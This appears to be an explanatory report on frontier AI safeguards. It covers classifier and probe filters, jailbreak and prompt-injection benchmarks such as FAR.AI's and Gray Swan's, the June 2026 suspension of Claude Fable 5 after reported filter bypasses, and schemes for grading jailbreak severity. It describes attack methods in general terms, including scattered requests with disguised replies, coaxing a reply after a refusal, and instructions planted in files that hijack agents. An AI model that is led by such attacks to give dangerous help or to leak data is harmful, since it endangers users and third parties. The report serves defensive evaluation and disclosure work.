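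Checking every exchange takes a lot of compute. In Cunningham and colleagues' two-classifier system, the smaller classifier used about 77% of the total because it processed all the traffic. An input check also has to finish before the reply can start, so longer prompts delay the reply more. A probe avoids most of the compute, but the second classifier must still read the long exchanges that the probe passes on.

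Developers use a checker smaller than the model it guards to save money. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes and found that the larger ones were consistently more robust. The larger input classifiers also lost less accuracy on unfamiliar attacks. A small checker may fail to interpret a disguised request that the main model interprets correctly. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt described a similar mismatch between a model's abilities and its safety training, but here the mismatch is between two separate systems. A checker as large as the main model would narrow the gap, but running it on every request could nearly double the computing bill.

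The probe helps here too, because it draws on the main model's processing of the text. But if the drift that Chen and colleagues measured in small open models also occurs in larger ones, the probe could miss a request for the same reason the model failed to refuse it. The separate classifier offers some protection against this. Cunningham and colleagues found that its scores agreed less closely with the probe's than with those of another separate classifier, which suggests that the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. Combining them worked better than using either alone.

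When a filter checks a long prompt passage by passage, false alarms add up, as they did across the forty invoices, and the filter could miss a request that is harmful only when its parts are read together. Giving the whole prompt one score keeps the parts together, but a small hostile passage then barely changes the score.

Training runs into a related difficulty, because a label describes a whole exchange while the harm may lie in a few sentences. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless page and only one turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe to rate that page as 50% likely to be harmful. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this by giving each position *t* in the exchange a different weight in training:

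wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(z̄/τ)

Here z̄ₜ is the probe's score averaged over the latest 16 tokens, the sum covers every position, and τ controls how strongly training concentrates on the highest scores. The harmless page gets a low score and so almost no weight, which lets the probe rate it as safe without penalty. Averaging over 16 tokens keeps one alarming word from triggering a block. In tests on recorded jailbreaks, combining the weighting and averaging reduced successful attacks more than either did alone.

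Those tests used exchanges of at most 20,000 tokens, or 2% of a million-token window. When Sharma and colleagues compared classifiers of different sizes, they left examples of more than 100,000 tokens out of the training data. Neither the tests nor the comparison shows how well a filter works on the longest prompts that current models accept.

### What replies and whole conversations reveal

The useful answer an attacker needs is usually much shorter than a very long prompt. An output classifier can judge that answer without first finding the request in the prompt. This may be why none of the successful attacks in Sharma and colleagues' contest used many-shot jailbreaking, which normally produces an openly harmful reply.

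An exchange classifier can also catch harm that was scattered through the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues found that such attacks often became detectable once the model began to reply, because the reply brought the pieces together. Disguising the reply as well makes detection harder, but it also gives the model more work and may make its answer less competent. When the team tested two attacks that scattered the request and disguised the reply, Claude Opus 4's score on the GPQA Diamond science test fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49.0% with the other. An attacker would therefore have received much worse help, though the difference between the two scores suggests that a better attack might reduce the model's performance less.

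Neither check catches harm that appears only across several conversations. Offline monitoring might, but it needs records of past conversations, which some business customers do not allow Anthropic to keep. Anthropic plans to let these customers store the records on systems they control and, by default, do any human review themselves. Until that is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 without Anthropic retaining their data, which presumably leaves the company much less to search for signs of misuse.

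## How well do current models hold?

Most public figures on model safety come from the developers' own tests, as iAfrica notes, and each developer chooses what to measure. FAR.AI's leaderboard and Gray Swan's tracker each test several companies' models against the same attacks. FAR.AI tests how models respond to users seeking dangerous help, while Gray Swan's tracker also covers instructions that a third party plants in material an agent works with.

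### FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks

For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. They rewrote most of them because developers tend to block exact copies of well-known prompts. Software combined the techniques at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer assembled another 500 by hand. The core techniques are mostly social engineering, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview with FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave. The leaderboard therefore largely measures how well models resist elaborate combinations of persuasion techniques.

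The team wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical questions that outside experts had reviewed, and half stated a harmful aim plainly. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it got useful answers to at least 75% of the requests in one domain. To save money, the team first tried each attack on eight requests per domain, then on 24, and dropped it if it worked on fewer than half at either stage. They tested the remaining attacks on all 72.

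| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 hand-picked attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

The totals are 448 attacks for Grok and 249 for Gemini. The press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) calls Grok's 448 attacks "distinct", but many of them share techniques, so the number of separate weaknesses is smaller.

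Attacks hand-picked by an expert did much better than random ones against the weaker models. About 6% of the random attacks were universal jailbreaks for Grok, compared with 77% of the hand-picked ones. For Gemini, the shares were about 2% and 46%. Both kinds of attack tended to succeed in the same domains (the correlation was 0.93), so the expert mostly found more ways to exploit the same weaknesses.

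Newer models were not always safer. The hand-picked attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on its successor, Grok 4.5. But in the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3.

FAR.AI attacked the models through the companies' paid services, so the results include whatever filters the companies run there. The team also sent every request ten times without a jailbreak. Grok 4.5 gave a useful answer at least once to 15 of these 360 plain requests. Anthropic's system blocked all of them before Claude Fable 5 began to reply. OpenAI's system blocked most of the biology and cyber requests to GPT-5.6 Sol but fewer than 3% of the chemical ones, so the model's own refusals or later checks must have stopped almost all the rest. Two products with the same score of zero can therefore depend on different layers, and a long prompt that weakens refusals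 but not filters might affect one much more than the other.

### What "none found" rules out

If a share *p* of possible attacks of this kind were universal jailbreaks, the chance of finding none in *n* random draws would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest share still reasonably compatible with finding none. That share is about 0.2% for 1,500 draws and about 0.3% for 1,000.

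The larger figure is safer to use here because only 1,000 of the attacks were drawn at random. Nearly half of the 500 hand-picked attacks broke Gemini and over three-quarters broke Grok, but none broke the other two models. This shows that those two models resisted a skilled person's favourite combinations, but it can't be used to estimate the success rate across all attacks, because the 500 were not a random sample.

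A share below 0.3% can still be a large number, because the 67 techniques allow more than 100 million valid combinations, and 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000. The 0.3% figure is also an upper limit only for attacks built from these techniques, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says that FAR.AI deliberately held some attacks back.

The 75% threshold excludes attacks that work on, say, half the requests in a domain, although these could still give an attacker dangerous answers. Errors in the automated grading made the threshold even stricter. Team members checked 600 replies by hand and found that the grader had counted 2.3% of the failures as successes and missed 23.6% of the successes. At those rates, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. In biology, where the grader missed a third of successes, even an attack that always worked would score about 67%.

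These calculations probably exaggerate the problem, because the team deliberately sampled many replies that the grader had marked as failures. Ten attacks did pass the biology threshold on Grok 4.3. Still, some of the biology zeros on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro may be due to the grader. Filtering must also explain some of them, since the companies' systems blocked over 80% of plain biology requests to each model before it replied.

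Missed successes are less likely to explain the zeros for Claude and GPT. The checkers read 100 replies from each of two slightly older models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and concluded that none was a real success. However, the checkers were not weapons experts, and the team did not test whether the answers it counted as successes on other models were accurate.

### What the dollar figures mean

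The $58 and $278 are averages, calculated by dividing what the team spent on random attacks against each model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. They imply that the team spent about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini.

This method gives no answer when the number found is zero, so the $14,200 comes from a different calculation. It imagines an attacker who takes combinations in random order, tries each on eight requests and tests it fully only if it works on at least four. The full test uses 103 requests, enough to distinguish a success rate of 85% from one of 75% fairly reliably. The attacker stops at the first combination that passes. The average cost is:

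cost = c · [8 + s(103 − 8)] · (N/W) · R

Here c is the price of one attempt, s is the share of combinations that pass the short test, and N is the number of combinations. W is the number expected to pass both tests, so an attacker has to go through N/W combinations on average to find one that does. R raises the cost when the successful combinations are near-copies of one another, because there are then fewer distinct ideas to find.

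When no combination works, W is close to zero and the cost has no limit. The team therefore set W to 3, because a pool with three successes on average would have about a 5% chance of showing none. With 1,000 combinations, an attacker would then have to try at least 333 on average. This gives the same lower bound of $14,200 for Grok's and Gemini's biology safeguards and for every domain of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The bound mainly reflects how much testing the team did, so it can't be used to rank the unbroken models by strength. It also applies to average spending, so a lucky attacker could pay less.

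The "hundredfold" gap in FAR.AI's publicity comes from comparing results across these two methods. When Timm and colleagues applied the second method to all four models, a universal jailbreak cost $102 to $206 on Grok and $307 to $581 on Gemini, depending on the domain and excluding biology. By that method, jailbreaking the unbroken models would cost at least 69 times as much as jailbreaking Grok and at least 24 times as much as jailbreaking Gemini. The ranking stayed the same under every assumption the team tried, but the dollar amounts varied widely. For cyber requests to Grok, they ranged from $24 for the simple average to $954 for an attacker who skips the short test.

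All the prices assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. The announcement claims that $58 was enough for an attack that worked on Grok "across every domain we tested", but the paper contradicts this. It reports no universal jailbreak for Grok in biology, and most of the random jailbreaks worked in only one domain.

### How much of this concerns long prompts and files?

FAR.AI's test covers prompt complexity much better than prompt length. Its techniques include prompts laid out as documents or code, and a small-scale version of many-shot jailbreaking, but the paper gives no results by prompt length. Each attack was a single message, sometimes with a scripted follow-up, and the models had no tools and no collection of files to search.

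Adding more to a prompt does not necessarily make it a better attack. The team never used more than one encoding or other transformation at a time, because stacking them tended to make prompts unreadable to the models. The expert also left out many techniques that the random attacks included. The five of these highlighted in the paper made little difference or slightly reduced success.

The scores of zero for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore good evidence that these models resist familiar tricks in new combinations. They provide little evidence of how the models handle a prompt of several hundred thousand tokens, and none of how they handle instructions hidden in an honest user's files.

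### Planted instructions within 15 attacks

Gray Swan's tracker measures the chance that at least one of 15 attacks using hidden instructions will hijack an agent. In December 2026, iAfrica reported rates of 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon, with slightly higher rates for Anthropic's models. The highest rate was 94.3%, for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Nvidia and Moonshot both release open-weight models, which iAfrica says were generally easier to manipulate than closed ones.

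Google's lead does not extend to users who ask for help with chemical or biological weapons. In Gray Swan's tests of safeguards against such requests, attempts to jailbreak Gemini 4 Neon, another Gemini model, succeeded two to four times as often as attempts on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The comparison is indirect because the models differ, but the result fits the earlier point that the two problems need different defences.

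If the attacks were independent, the formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, would also let us estimate the success rate of a single attack from the 15-attack scores. A rate of 2.3% within 15 attacks would mean about 0.16% per attack, and a rate of 94.3% would mean about 17%. The gap between the models would therefore be over 100-fold for one attack, compared with about 40-fold for 15. It is smaller for 15 attacks because success rates cannot exceed 100%.

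Results from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, show that real attacks are far from independent.

| Attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 | Measured success | Expected if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% |

One reason for the shortfall is that some tasks are much easier to hijack than others. Suppose each attack has a 30% chance of success on half the tasks and no chance on the rest. The average is 15%, so the formula would predict a 91% chance of success within 15 attacks. The real figure would be about 50%, because more attempts don't help on the tasks where nothing works. Another reason is that many attacks are rewordings of the same trick, so when one fails, the others probably will too.

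Both effects make working backwards underestimate the rate for a single attack, so the true figure for Gemini 4 Argon is probably somewhat above 0.16%.

### What developers report

Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5 also include a Gray Swan benchmark of planted instructions, with 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. A single attack succeeded 0.2% of the time, The Space Lab reports. The 2.0% success rate within 15 attacks, mentioned earlier, is therefore slightly below the 3% expected if attacks were independent. The corresponding 15-attack rates were 2.6% for Claude Mythos 5, 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 5.9% for Claude Sonnet 5. Opus 4.8 originally took over requests blocked by Fable 5's filters, so a fallback can reduce one risk while leaving an agent somewhat easier to hijack.

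Anthropic separately tested Opus 5 as a web-browsing agent. Attacks succeeded 3.70% of the time against the model with reasoning on. None succeeded in 129 scenarios once Anthropic added safeguards that scan what the model reads and check risky actions before the agent takes them. As with FAR.AI's zeros, a true failure rate of up to about 2.3% is still compatible with that result if the scenarios were a random sample. The safeguards probably help, but 129 scenarios are too few to show that failures are extremely rare.

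Other companies publish less than Anthropic about prompt injection. VentureBeat compared what four developers had disclosed by spring 2026. Anthropic covered tool use, coding, computer use and browsing, and showed how success rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI's document for GPT-5.5 gave a single score for known attacks through connectors, which link a model to outside services. Google had published no injection test for Gemini 3, and Meta had published one for its Llama models. A company that reports success after 100 attempts will look worse than one that reports success after a single attempt, even if its model is safer.

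### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

An attacker who can adapt can also use every attack on a fixed list, so with the same access and budget they should do at least as well as the list. A fixed test therefore gives only a lower bound on how vulnerable a model is, because other attacks may work even if every attack on the list fails.

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards uses this logic. A model meets it if no known or easily found version of the listed jailbreaks can reliably get useful help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues say that meeting the standard does not make a model secure. Failing it is more informative, because other developers already use defences that stop these attacks. Their recommendations include monitoring a model's reasoning and internal signals, filtering inputs and outputs independently, and testing techniques in combination instead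 of alone.

The team left attacks that adapt to a particular model for a later version of the standard, because finding one takes many queries to the live model, which was too expensive to repeat for every combination and request. The team acknowledges that these attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks stop making progress.

Adaptive attacks can succeed far more often than off-the-shelf ones. Help Net Security reports that off-the-shelf injections succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against two small models trained with PIPETTE, compared with up to 10% for the adaptive attacks described earlier. Some of the difference is because the adaptive attacks targeted known weak spots. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk based on Gray Swan's contests, Zou argued that fixed benchmarks create a false sense of security. Gray Swan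 has a commercial interest in that argument, but the PIPETTE results, which come from university researchers, also support it.

Fixed lists also become less useful over time because developers can train on them. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private for this reason. FAR.AI's rewriting of public prompts serves a similar purpose, although a developer could still train against the published techniques.

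Adaptive tests are harder to compare, because the score depends on who attacks and how hard they try. In Gray Swan's contest of November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models. They succeeded 157,308 times, or 2.8% of the time, but all of these successes came from 1,179 people, who averaged about 133 each. A contest with only those people would have produced a higher rate against the same models.

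Attack success rates per message ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Even at 0.3%, contestants would have broken Terra more than 600 times if it received an average share of the messages.

### One model, many scores

The results for Claude Opus 4.5 show how much a score depends on the test. All of these figures describe the same model.

| Test | What the score counts | Success rate |
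|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues | Planted instructions, per contest attempt | 0.5% |
| Conley and Chang | Harmful requests, single prompt | 2.19% |
| The Decoder, on Gray Swan's benchmark | Strong injection attacks, one attempt | 4.7% |
| Conley and Chang | Harmful requests, over several turns | 11.16% |
| The Decoder, on Gray Swan's benchmark | Strong injection attacks, within 100 attempts | 63.0% |

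The 0.5% contest rate and the 4.7% benchmark rate both come from Gray Swan. The contest rate includes contestants' failed experiments, while the benchmark used attacks that Gray Swan already considered very strong. Comparing one model's contest score with another's benchmark score could easily make the weaker model look ten times safer.

Even scores with the same label may not be comparable. Claude Opus 5's attack success rate within 15 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark is 2.0%, and Gemini 4 Argon's is 2.3%. But the tracker refers to version 2.0 of its injection benchmark, while Anthropic's result dates from the summer and may come from an earlier version. On the tracker, Anthropic's models rank behind Google's.

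There is no agreed way to compare safeguards across models even within biology, according to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI. A ranking of models is therefore most reliable within one version of one test, and even then it may change when the attacker gets more turns, as it did in Cisco's study.

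## How should a report of a successful jailbreak be judged?

A benchmark score usually comes with a description of the test, but a claim that someone has jailbroken a new model may come with only a few screenshots or a summary by someone who has not published the details. Two such claims about Claude Fable 5 appeared within days of its release in June 2026, and the second led the US government to restrict the model. Anthropic and the government seem to have disagreed more about how much the model's behavior mattered than about what it had done.

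### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. A source close to the company said it had told the government the date several times and heard no objection (Axios, *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Soon after the release, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator claimed on X to have "liberated" Fable 5, but Anthropic disputed the claim.

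On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, gave administration officials a report in which its researchers described getting past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. On Friday, June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to an Anthropic source, they gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. An administration official said in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had notified Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the models were now subject to export controls.

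The order barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

On June 26 the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after Anthropic reached an agreement with the Commerce Department that included new safeguards, as CyberScoop reported. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

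### Which layer failed, and which model replied?

Pliny posted screenshots of replies on subjects such as cybersecurity and explosives, along with what was supposedly Fable 5's system prompt. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic said the post showed only that a user could coax the model into continuing after it had refused. Anthropic described this as a familiar weakness of nearly all language models and said that exploiting it does not turn off the classifiers. It also said that some of the replies had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained general, publicly available information.

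Pliny may still have succeeded by Microsoft's definition, because refusal training is a safeguard and it seems to have failed. Under Anthropic's narrower definition, an attack is a true jailbreak only if it gets past the core safeguards and gives meaningful help with something dangerous. To compare two reports, readers need to know which definition each one uses.

Anyone judging a report also needs to know which model replied. This is easy to get wrong with Fable 5, because a screenshot may leave out the notice that a weaker model has taken over a blocked request. The weaker model's reply could then be mistaken for a successful attack when it is evidence that the filter worked. The supposed system prompt is even weaker evidence of danger, because Anthropic does not treat leaks of its system prompts as a security risk and publishes the prompts itself.

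Anthropic said it had also reviewed recent use of the model and found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to get genuinely dangerous content. Outsiders cannot check this because they don't have the usage records.

### What Amazon's researchers found

Anthropic first described the Amazon report on the evening of the order, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It said the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. According to the company, this had revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. The US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private companies and Anthropic's own teams had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if every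 developer had to withdraw a model over a narrow jailbreak, nearly all new releases would stop.

On June 30 Anthropic added that, in one case, Fable 5 had also written code that demonstrated how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic had by then tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

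If those tests are right, the bypass gave an attacker nothing new. But Fable 5's filter is supposed to block exploit writing, so it did fail. Anthropic classed the bypass as minor because the result was harmless, so that rating is little evidence of how reliably the filter would stop a more dangerous exploit.

Government officials took the bypass more seriously. Sources told Axios that Amazon's researchers had reached parts of the Mythos model that posed a national security threat. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said it could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. An official said the government did not see other models as national security threats, because none exceeded the level Mythos had set.

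The officials may have been concerned that someone had bypassed the filter on an unusually capable model, regardless of what the model then produced. Comparing its answers with those of weaker models cannot show what else the same technique might have made it produce. However, the officials Axios quoted did not name anything dangerous that the technique had produced, and Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details.

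Two outside opinions support Anthropic, though both have limitations. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents, but Anthropic had given her the report. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The centre had little reason to flatter a company that its own department had just restricted, but this is a secondhand account of its opinion.

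Fable 5's result of zero in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* does not settle the dispute, because Amazon's researchers reportedly made a request that looked like routine maintenance rather than an elaborate attack like FAR.AI's.

The request was also short and plain, which is evidence against the idea that only very long prompts now work. WireByte's *US Bans Fable 5* (2026) refers to "a series of prompts", so the researchers may have sent several messages, and the codebase itself may have been long. But neither Anthropic nor the officials suggested that length had helped. The request probably worked because programmers ask for the same thing every day.

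### Four questions about severity

Anthropic and the government had no agreed scale for judging how serious the bypass was. When Anthropic announced Fable 5's return, it said it was developing one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Fortune (2026) reported that the plan included a common score and a shared playbook for responding to jailbreaks. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported that the scale would account for a jailbreak's outcome and impact, not just whether one was possible.

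Anthropic published a draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale in July. In November the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. Both deal only with cybersecurity and rate jailbreaks on essentially the same four questions.

On both scales, capability gain is what an attacker can do with the jailbroken model that they could not do with existing tools. Anthropic's draft illustrates it with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. When no other tool could find the flaw, a jailbroken model that did would have given an attacker a large gain. Finding it today would score zero, because every scanner already detects it. Unreliable results also lower the score, because an attacker who has to pick out the few correct ones supplies much of the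 expertise.

A successful jailbreak should be judged partly on its breadth, meaning how many tasks the technique works on. A technique that works on many vulnerabilities lets an attacker repeat the attack against new targets. In Anthropic's draft, a technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero for breadth.

One criterion is how much effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack. Anthropic considers skill in using language models under this criterion and skill in hacking under capability gain. A jailbreak that is useful only to expert hackers might still require nothing more than pasting in a prompt.

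Anthropic's draft includes a score for how easily someone else could obtain the technique. A technique scores zero if finding it took months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter has kept it confidential, and it gets the full score if it is already public.

These questions apply to prompts of any length. A prompt of several hundred thousand tokens might take weeks to develop, but once someone publishes it, copying it takes no more skill than copying a short one. Length may make a jailbreak harder to discover but no less dangerous afterwards.

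### How the two scales differ

The Forum's framework resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* in Tom's Hardware, the framework combines capability gain and capability scope into a measure of severity, and ease of deployment and ease of discovery into a measure of likelihood. It adds the two to get the final rating.

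| | Anthropic's draft (July 2026) | Frontier Model Forum's version 1.0 (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Individual scores | Four, with a maximum of 4 for capability gain | Four, each from 0 to 3 |
| Highest capability gain | Expert-level results, or much faster work for experts, with severe consequences if misused | Attacks similar to those the model could carry out without safeguards |
| Capability gain of 0 | Scoring stops and the jailbreak counts as "Informational" | No improvement on existing tools, so ordinary policies and security ratings apply |
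| Final rating | Five levels, each several times as serious as the one below | Low to critical |
| Limits on the rating | Assessors may raise the calculated level but not lower it | Capability gain acts as both a floor and a ceiling |

The rule about raising the level gives Anthropic's assessors some discretion. They might use it when a narrow or unreliable technique has uncovered a serious new flaw in widely used software, or when a jailbreak will take a long time to fix. The Forum's floor may partly serve the same purpose, since it keeps a narrow jailbreak's rating up when the capability gain is high.

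The Forum's definition of the highest capability gain could cause confusion when the jailbroken model is weak. A jailbreak that completely removes the model's safeguards suggests a score of 3, because the model then performs like one without safeguards. But the same jailbreak should score 0 if better tools are freely available. The 0 presumably takes priority, because the framework is meant to measure how much a jailbreak improves on what attackers already have.

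The Forum is taking comments until December 21, 2026, and advises against relying on the framework in the meantime. Tom's Hardware found the two documents "strikingly similar" but could not confirm whether Anthropic helped write the later one. Kumari says the Forum plans to test the first version on different jailbreaks.

On either scale, the Amazon case's score depends mostly on capability gain. If Anthropic's comparison tests are right, the case scores zero, no matter how short the request was or how easily others could copy it. If the technique could also have unlocked abilities that only Mythos had, the score would be higher. Finding out would require trying the technique on harder tasks and comparing the results with those of other models.

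### Scoring an invented case

Suppose a researcher finds a prompt that gets a well-guarded model to identify serious flaws in one type of business software. The jailbroken model finds about two-thirds of these flaws. Widely available models find a few, and the same model without safeguards would find nearly all. The prompt doesn't work for other kinds of attack. A user needs no special skill with language models but has to restart the process occasionally. The researcher found the prompt after a week of work with an ordinary account and has told only the developer.

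| Component | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 2 | Clearly better than existing tools, but worse than the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | 1 | Works on many programs, but only for one kind of task |
| Ease of deployment | 2 | Needs little skill, but someone has to supervise it |
| Ease of discovery | 1 | Needs no special access or large budget, but took a week and is not public |

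Severity and likelihood each score 3 out of 6, for a total of 6 out of 12. The middle scores involve some judgment, and another assessor might give 2 for ease of discovery because the researcher needed only an ordinary account.

If the researcher published the prompt, ease of discovery would rise to 3 and the total to 8. The developer would then have good reason to treat the report as more urgent, even though the model's capabilities would not have changed.

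Now suppose another company releases a model that finds the same flaws without a jailbreak. The rating measures only how much danger the jailbreak adds, so capability gain falls to 0 and the ceiling lowers the overall rating, however high the other three scores are. The original filter has not improved, and the businesses using the software are probably in more danger than before, because attackers no longer need the jailbreak.

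### What the scales can miss

Because the baseline includes other companies' models, one developer's weak safeguards can make jailbreaks of everyone else's models look less serious. If attackers can easily jailbreak one model to get help with a task, they gain little by getting the same help from a better-defended model. Comparing against this baseline is a sensible way to decide what to fix first, but it would be a poor way to judge whether the industry as a whole is safe, since every jailbreak could score low while all the models were providing dangerous help.

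Someone also has to measure the baseline, which may require access to models without their safeguards. Axios reported in July that federal agencies had until August 1 to establish a classified process for assessing what frontier models can do. That process could help the government check a developer's claims, but outside researchers still couldn't check those claims or the government's assessment.

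The scales also fit malicious users better than malicious files. If text planted in an invoice makes an agent send a confidential document to a stranger, the attacker has gained access to the document but no new hacking ability, so the capability gain could be zero even though the damage is serious. Kumari cites Microsoft's advice to judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access or automated actions, rather than by the jailbreak technique alone. The Forum's framework allows for this, because a flaw that scores zero may still be harmful and should be assessed with ordinary security ratings.

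### Who grades a report, and who can submit one?

Developers have a conflict of interest when they grade reports about their own models, even on a shared scale. In their essay for AI Frontiers, which predates the Forum's framework, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI and Rich Barton-Cooper of MATS, an AI safety organisation, argue that developers have a reason to understate severity because they like to advertise how well their models withstand testing. They add that most developers do not publish their grading standards, so one company may dismiss a jailbreak that another would put in its highest category. FAR.AI tests models for several developers before release. Gleave reports that these developers listen to its findings but dispute their severity, and decide for themselves when to update their safeguards.

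Independent researchers may struggle to report a jailbreak at all. Looking for harmful replies can break a company's terms of use, and the legal protections for people who report ordinary software flaws may not clearly cover jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from responding, because a record of known risks could help someone prove negligence.

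OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers must be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement to take part. Anthropic forbids participants to discuss even fixed jailbreaks without its permission. A researcher who finds a technique that works on several companies' models may therefore be unable to warn the others. Someone who refuses to sign can publish the technique, which would help attackers, or keep quiet, which leaves the flaw in place.

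Gleave and Barton-Cooper accept that secrecy has a legitimate purpose, because publishing a working jailbreak before the developer fixes it could cause serious harm. They propose a limited period of secrecy instead of an indefinite one. Researchers could describe their work in general terms once the developer had fixed the flaw or the period had ended, and could warn governments and other affected companies in the meantime. Developers would also publish their grading standards, and an independent expert could hear appeals.

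Google says a disclosure programme is not the right way to handle jailbreaks. It says fixing them takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it relies on feedback buttons and forms in its products. Gleave and Barton-Cooper reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. They also tried Google's forms and found that they could report individual replies but not describe a technique. Google's argument is stronger for weaknesses that come from how models learn, such as the many-shot effect, than for particular prompts that a classifier can learn to block.

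After the suspension, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where anyone can submit a possible cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers may report the same technique to other companies and can publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The programme doesn't pay them and doesn't cover biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic has also said that it is creating a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock, and that it will begin countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms them.

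Gleave and Barton-Cooper eventually want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them, warn every affected developer and coordinate publication. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the same process, though developers can still choose whether to respond.
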